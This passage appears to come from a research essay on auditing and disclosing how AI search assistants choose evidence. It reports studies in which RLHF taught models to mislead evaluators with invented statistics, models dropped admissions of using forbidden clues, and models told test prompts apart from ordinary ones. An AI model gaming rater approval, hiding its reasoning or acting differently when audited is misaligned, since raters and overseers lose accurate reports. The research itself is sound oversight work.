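The limit of ten citations was essential because, in trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A summary of an AI's choices in an interface with room for many passages could therefore miss a preference that matters when there is room for only three.

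Song and colleagues found that models favor some websites over others. They rated websites with a method like the one used to rank chess players, which accounts for how strong each website's competitors were. For the four most common websites in each of three types of search, 110 of 144 model-website combinations showed a statistically significant preference for or against the website. The median effect was 15 percentage points for preferred websites and −18 for avoided ones.

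One relabeling test swapped the website labels on pairs of equally suitable items. Depending on the model, the preferred label raised an item's chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for academic papers.

Both studies show that researchers can measure an AI's preferences, but neither measured its preference for supporting passages, the preference that matters most to a rater.

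In the citation sentences studied by Liu and colleagues, 21% of the original citations were supporting and 19% were contrasting, meaning they disagreed with the cited work or treated it as a competitor. Only 11% to 17% of the models' replacements were contrasting. For GPT-5.1, the ratio of supporting to contrasting citations was about 2.6 times the human ratio. If a search assistant had a selection factor of 2.6, one supporting passage from it would justify a belief of 60%. But these models cited from memory, without a candidate pool, so 2.6 is only a weak indication of how large the factor might be.

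### Who should write the summary

An outside auditor can know exactly what the AI passed over by building the pool of sources it chooses from. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit in which the first search on a question always returned the same ten saved articles, whatever the AI searched for. Nine of them came from three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning sources. Six models saw the articles in the same shuffled order, so differences between their choices could not come from the search engine. *CITECHOICE* (2026) also uses saved sources. It tells the model that it is part of a real search product and doesn't mention that the test compares documents, since a model that recognizes a test might choose more even-handedly than usual.

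Auditors could label passages with a procedure like the one in *DeepTRACE*, which has a language model sort statements by whether they agree with an opinionated question, disagree with it or do neither. If the audited system runs on an open model, auditors may be able to record each candidate's probability directly instead of estimating the selection rule from repeated runs. Xiao and colleagues did this at every search round for the public research agent they studied.

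Such audits can mislead because their pools of evidence are artificial. An AI that searches only for supporting evidence will look balanced if the auditor's search tool always returns evidence on both sides. An audit with saved pools measures only the selection rule, so the laboratory also needs logs from ordinary use to find out what the AI's own searches return.

Those logs can also train a statistical model to predict the AI's choices. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* describes a model that predicted which pages ChatGPT would cite, using signals such as a page's rank on Google and how often OpenAI's API returned it. Given one page that ChatGPT had cited and one that it had not, the model ranked the cited page higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could score only pages found through Google or the API, which included about a quarter of the pages ChatGPT cited.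 A company with its own logs would not have this limit, but it would still need to label which side each page takes, because the model's inputs did not include that.

Raters can't read a fitted model directly. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for expressing such a model as a few preferences in plain language, which people can inspect and edit. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movie choices, with about 450 people each, the method improved predictions of choices that weren't used to fit the model, and participants' edits improved them further. But these participants were correcting descriptions of their own preferences. For an AI's choices, the equivalent editor would be the AI, which may not know its own preferences.

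### Asking the AI about its own habits

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this kind of self-knowledge by giving models preferences they could not have guessed. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models to make new choices and to report how heavily they weighed each attribute.

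| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not trained, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last two rows matter most for behavior summaries, because most of a search assistant's habits are unintended. Practice at reporting trained preferences also improved reports about untrained ones. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own weights is about 0.80. But with a correlation of 0.7, the reports account for only about half of the variation in the actual weights, and a rater cares mainly about the weight on supporting passages. Both models date from 2024, so newer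 ones may do better.

A follow-up shows that a model can learn a preference well before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models of several sizes and tested them during training. At an early checkpoint, the largest model's choices already matched the intended weights closely (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in training, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned the choices about as well but never learned to report them, and two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices. Similarly, an update could change how an AI selects evidence while the AI continues to describe its old habits, or habits it never had.

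Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognize reliable reports without checking them against behavior. They compared which parts of a model influenced its choices with which parts influenced its reports. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. The method is promising for preferences that rarely affect visible behavior, but it requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on these artificial preferences.

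Evidence about sources is less encouraging. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* compared models' stated rankings of sources with the sources they favored when choosing between otherwise identical items. Agreement varied widely between models and types of source. For example, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to prefer news accounts with fewer followers when asked, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem by making models carry out the tasks they choose, so it measures choices rather than statements.

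An AI's account of how it chooses evidence is most useful as a list of things for an auditor to check. If the AI reports that it prefers government websites, the auditor can swap the source labels on some passages and see whether its choices change.

### One average or many conditional summaries

How often an AI chooses a source can depend on the topic, so a single average can be wrong for every topic it covers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* over other venues 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

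The same can happen with the selection factor. Suppose half the questions in the log are contested, the factor is 20 on those and 3.3 on the rest, and 60% of every pool is supportive. On average, 90% of the passages shown are then supportive, so the summary gives a factor of 6.

| | Belief after one supporting passage | Belief after three |
|---|---|---|
| Using the average factor of 6 | 56% | 66% |
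| Correct for contested questions | 52% | 56% |
| Correct for other questions | 59% | 74% |

The error is small for one passage but grows with each additional one, because the rater repeats the same mistake. On contested questions, a rater who uses the average ends up 10 points too confident after three passages. A rater who ignored selection altogether would do worse, ending up at 89% instead of 56%.

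Splitting the log into topics reduces this error but leaves less data for each topic. If a log of 1,000 shown passages covers 50 topics, each topic has only 20 passages, about two of them contrary. If the factor estimated from so few passages is 6, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 26. A statistician would move each topic's estimate towards the overall average, and move it further for topics with less data.

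The best way to divide the questions is the one that changes the factor most, which may not be by subject area. Dividing them by wording may work well, since a question that assumes an answer can affect both how the AI searches and what it chooses. The purpose of the text may matter too. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested wrote contrasting citations less often in discussion sections than in the average section, while human authors wrote them more often there. Raters don't need to see all of these numbers, because software can identify the type of question and display only the summary that applies.

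### How quickly a summary goes out of date

ChatGPT's citation patterns change substantially within weeks, but a model's preferences may last longer than its particular citations. In tests by Alemohammad and colleagues, models from different generations and companies had many of the same preferences among papers, which suggests that a new version will often keep the previous version's preferences.

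Other habits can change quickly. In a statistical model predicting which pages ChatGPT would cite, signals based on search rank accounted for 50% of the total importance with GPT-5.3 Instant but 35% with GPT-5.5 Instant. Song and colleagues showed that ordinary preference training can even reverse a habit. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labeled with invented websites, always rewarding the product that better met the request. When later choosing between equally good products, the models picked a website 70% to 75% of the time if its label had been on the better product in 80% of training pairs, and 25% to 28% of the time if it had been on the better product in only 20%. A developer could therefore change an AI's source preferences unintentionally by using training data in which some sources happen to be better.

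Every summary should name the model version and the dates it covers, and the laboratory should repeat a short test after each update. Suppose the laboratory saves 100 pools of passages, each 60% supportive, and the AI shows one passage from each. With a factor of 6, meaning the AI is six times as likely to choose a given supportive passage as a given contrary one, about ten of the 100 shown passages will be contrary. With a factor of 20, about three will be. If the laboratory investigates whenever fewer than five are contrary, it will detect a change from 6 to 20 about 78% of the time, with a false alarm after about 2% of updates that change nothing. This test can't detect changes in the search engine or the AI's queries, because it reuses saved pools, so the laboratory also needs to label some new ones.

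### Testing a summary by prediction

If a summary makes the selection rule legible, people who read it should predict the AI's next choice better than people who don't. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a score for the explanations that models give of their own judgments:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it misleads. The test cases were real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. Cases that are too similar test little of the rule, and very different ones test the predictor's other knowledge of the model.

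The people making the predictions should be like the raters who will use the summary. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 5% of the possible improvement, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models improved much more on the same kind of task, by about 15 to 31 percentage points. A laboratory that tested its summaries only on language models could therefore greatly overestimate how much they help people. Hong and Roth also describe volunteers who changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question.

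For a selection rule, the test could use pairs of passages from the same pool, one supporting and one contrary, where the AI showed exactly one. Raters state the probability that it showed the supporting one. If the AI is six times as likely to show the supporting passage as the contrary one, the right answer is 6/7, or 86%. Even a rater who knows the rule perfectly can guess the shown passage only 86% of the time, or 50% if the AI has no preference, so scoring the stated probabilities is fairer than counting correct guesses. In the six-to-one case, the average squared error is 0.25 for a rater who always says 50%, 0.12 for one who always says 86%, and 0.14 for one who knows which side the AI favors but wrongly thinks it always shows the supporting passage.

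The two passages should match in publisher, length and rank. Otherwise raters could score well by learning that the AI often picks a certain website, which may have no bearing on whether the claim is true. Raters have to judge claims as well as predict the AI's choices, so they should also be tested on claims whose truth the laboratory knows. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, knowing the AI's accuracy rates did not improve people's judgments. Software could calculate the likelihood ratio, or the belief it implies, and display it next to the passages.

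## How training on rater approval could distort what is disclosed

A disclosure can be informative when a laboratory introduces it and become misleading later, because training changes how the AI behaves. The risk arises when the raters who read the disclosure also give the verdicts that the AI learns from. The process has four steps:

1. The rater sees an answer, the shown passages and a disclosure, such as "8 of the 10 passages found support this answer".
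2. A reassuring disclosure makes the rater more likely to approve.
3. The reward model learns to predict these verdicts, so it gives higher scores to answers whose disclosures look reassuring.
4. Training makes whatever the AI did before a high score more common, including its queries, its choice of passages and its wording.

Training on rater approval could distort disclosures even if the AI doesn't intend it. The training helps if giving correct answers is the easiest way to produce a reassuring disclosure, but there may be easier ways.

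Suppose the AI tells raters that each of several claims is true, and half of them are. Raters approve whenever at least seven of the ten passages found support the claim. With neutral queries, a passage supports a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.3, as in the running example. With leaning queries, such as "benefits of" a treatment, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7.

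| Queries | Answers that raters approve | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 97% |
| Leaning | 76% | 58% |

Leaning queries get almost four times as many approvals as neutral ones, so training on approval favors them. The count on the rater's screen is accurate for both kinds of query, and a pool sample would confirm the count because the sample comes from the same pool. If the AI then showed passages at random from that pool, a behavior summary would give a selection factor of 1, meaning no preference. The count, the pool sample and the behavior summary would all make the choice of passages look fair, because the bias is in the queries.

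This example is conjecture. The experiments below test parts of the process, but none trained a search assistant on verdicts from raters who saw a disclosure about its search.

### What raters reward

Some people reward the appearance of evidence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers by two anonymous models, most of them search assistants. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.285 in their statistical model), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users liked.

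Expert raters seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, reports a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. The preference for fewer citations that Hou and colleagues found comes from the same platform. So the pressure on an AI depends on who rates its answers, and the problem is probably worse for a company that trains on ordinary users' votes than for one that employs specialists.

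A reward model can also favor things that raters don't. When Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same answers, all four favored varied sources more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork, the only one built as a reward model, penalized extra citations more than three times as heavily as people did (12.8 percentage points per standard deviation, versus 3.5). None of the four could open the sources. An AI trained on such scores would adapt its citations to what the reward model favors, even if raters would not have noticed the difference.

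### More convincing without being more correct

The best-known experiment on this danger is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long texts and argue for its answers. One version learned from a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another from a reward model based on people's votes on general chatbot responses. They also rewarded a separate coding model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, to imitate how people check code.

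People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers could consult the text and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students could run the code and had ten minutes each.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
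| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on each program. The trained models picked out fragments of the text that seemed to support wrong answers and invented statistics that readers found convincing. Models that Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

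However, the training had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not see the texts. When they reran the version based on chatbot votes with a newer Llama model, full texts and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original faults, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions.

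The faults in the programming task were milder. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and related faults explained most of the effect in that task. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think this has already happened in products that learn from users' feedback. However, they question how strong the effect is in standard training with paid raters.

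*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that withholding the text from the reward model was realistic because raters with limited time can't check a long article either. This is a reasonable point for cited answers, because GopherCite's reward model had a similar limit. But a search assistant can read its own results, whereas Wen's model usually lacked the information to answer correctly and could improve its score only by arguing better. Neither team ran the most relevant test, which would let the AI read everything and show the reward model only what the AI quotes.

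### Effects on each kind of disclosure

Search queries can be biased even without training on approval, as Xiao and Yu found for some models when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. When they told models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol found or opened more opposing documents and became more accurate. The share of runs in which MiniMax M2.5 opened such documents rose by 7.0 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A query for opposing evidence would look good to a rater reading the log, so training could favor such queries even when they don't improve the answer. An AI could similarly raise its count of pages found by adding queries whose results it ignores.

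A description in the AI's own words is easier to distort, because the AI can change the description without changing the search. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested something similar in *Truthful or Fabricated?* They gave a small Llama model math problems and a "math book" containing the solution, which they told it not to use. The reward model scored correct answers lower if the explanation mentioned using the book. When they had the model write 16 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

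In a second task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" for a person in a sentence without relying on stereotypes about professions. Before training on the reward model's rankings, 13.7% of responses gave a stereotyped answer that depended on the profession without disclosing it. After training, that share rose to 20.8%. With a different reward model it barely changed (13.2%), so the increase isn't inevitable. These experiments used reward models instead of human raters, and tested explanations of reasoning rather than of searching. But a search assistant that discloses "I looked only for studies that agree" would probably lose approval in the same way, and training would favor leaving the sentence out.

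A behavior summary is harder for training to influence directly because it covers thousands of past choices, and changing one hardly affects the summary or the reward. The pressure on the summary is greater if a developer compares several versions of a model and releases the one with the best summary.

An audit may also fail to represent ordinary use. All six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones, although a model that recognizes a test might not act differently. If an AI's selection factor were 2 in audits but 6 in ordinary use, a rater who saw three supporting passages and relied on the audit would be 81% confident when the evidence justified only 66%.

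### Protecting the disclosure

Software can produce much of a disclosure without the AI's help, including the queries, the counts and the random sample. The AI then can't misreport these, but it can still influence what they show, for example by writing queries that lean toward one answer. Software can also test some of the reasons an AI gives. Ferreira and colleagues reran their model without the forbidden clue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response admitting that the model had used the clue, before the reward model scored it. In the pronoun task, this cut the share of misleading explanations after training from 20.8% to between 10.7% and 12.3%, depending on the exact rule for adding the sentence. The method made little difference in the math task, and it requires someone to know in advance which clue to remove.

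Drawing the pool sample after the answer is final prevents the model from tailoring the sample, but its queries still shape the pool. Over many questions, training can favor queries that tend to produce reassuring samples.

An independent search addresses that weakness. In the example above, raters who judged claims against a neutral second pool would approve 20% of answers whatever the AI searched for, so the AI would gain nothing from slanted queries. But it would still control the wording of its claim, and a vague claim is hard to contradict. Rewarding agreement with the second pool would also push the AI towards whatever most web pages say, including popular misconceptions.

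Re-estimating the behavior summary after every update doesn't show whether the AI behaves differently in audits than in ordinary use. To check that, the laboratory has to label pools from ordinary conversations, where there is no test for the AI to recognize. That takes more work, and the results arrive only after people have used the new version.

Another option is to keep the disclosure out of the reward. The interface could record the rater's verdict before revealing the disclosure, or one group of raters could give the reward while another reads the disclosures and evaluates the AI. Either arrangement removes most of the pressure to distort the disclosure. It also gives up much of the benefit, because the verdicts that train the AI would again come from people who see only the chosen passages, which rewards cherry-picking.

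The separation is also hard to maintain when the same raters do both jobs. If raters read the disclosure before giving a verdict, their verdict reflects it, so deleting the disclosure from the reward model's input is not enough. Even if they give each verdict first, they will learn over many questions which kinds of answers tend to come with bad disclosures, and judge later answers accordingly. Laboratories have struggled with simpler separations. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview affect its training signal in around 8% of training episodes.

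If the disclosure must affect the reward, the laboratory can reward the disclosure's accuracy instead of raters' approval. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) does this for explanations. A model earns a reward for mentioning a factor only if adding that factor to the prompt changes its decision, so it gains nothing by listing every possible factor. Rewarding correct answers alone may not be enough, since it did not make search agents' citations more faithful.

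The laboratory could instead reward a search assistant for how close the rater's stated probability comes to the truth. In the example with ten passages, a rater who assumes that the queries are neutral has an average squared error of 0.12 if they are neutral and 0.42 if they lean. A rater who always answered 50% would have an error of 0.25. This reward therefore favors neutral queries, whereas rewarding approval favors leaning ones. But the laboratory can compute it only for claims it already knows to be true or false, and an AI that learned to recognize those claims could still search differently on the rest.
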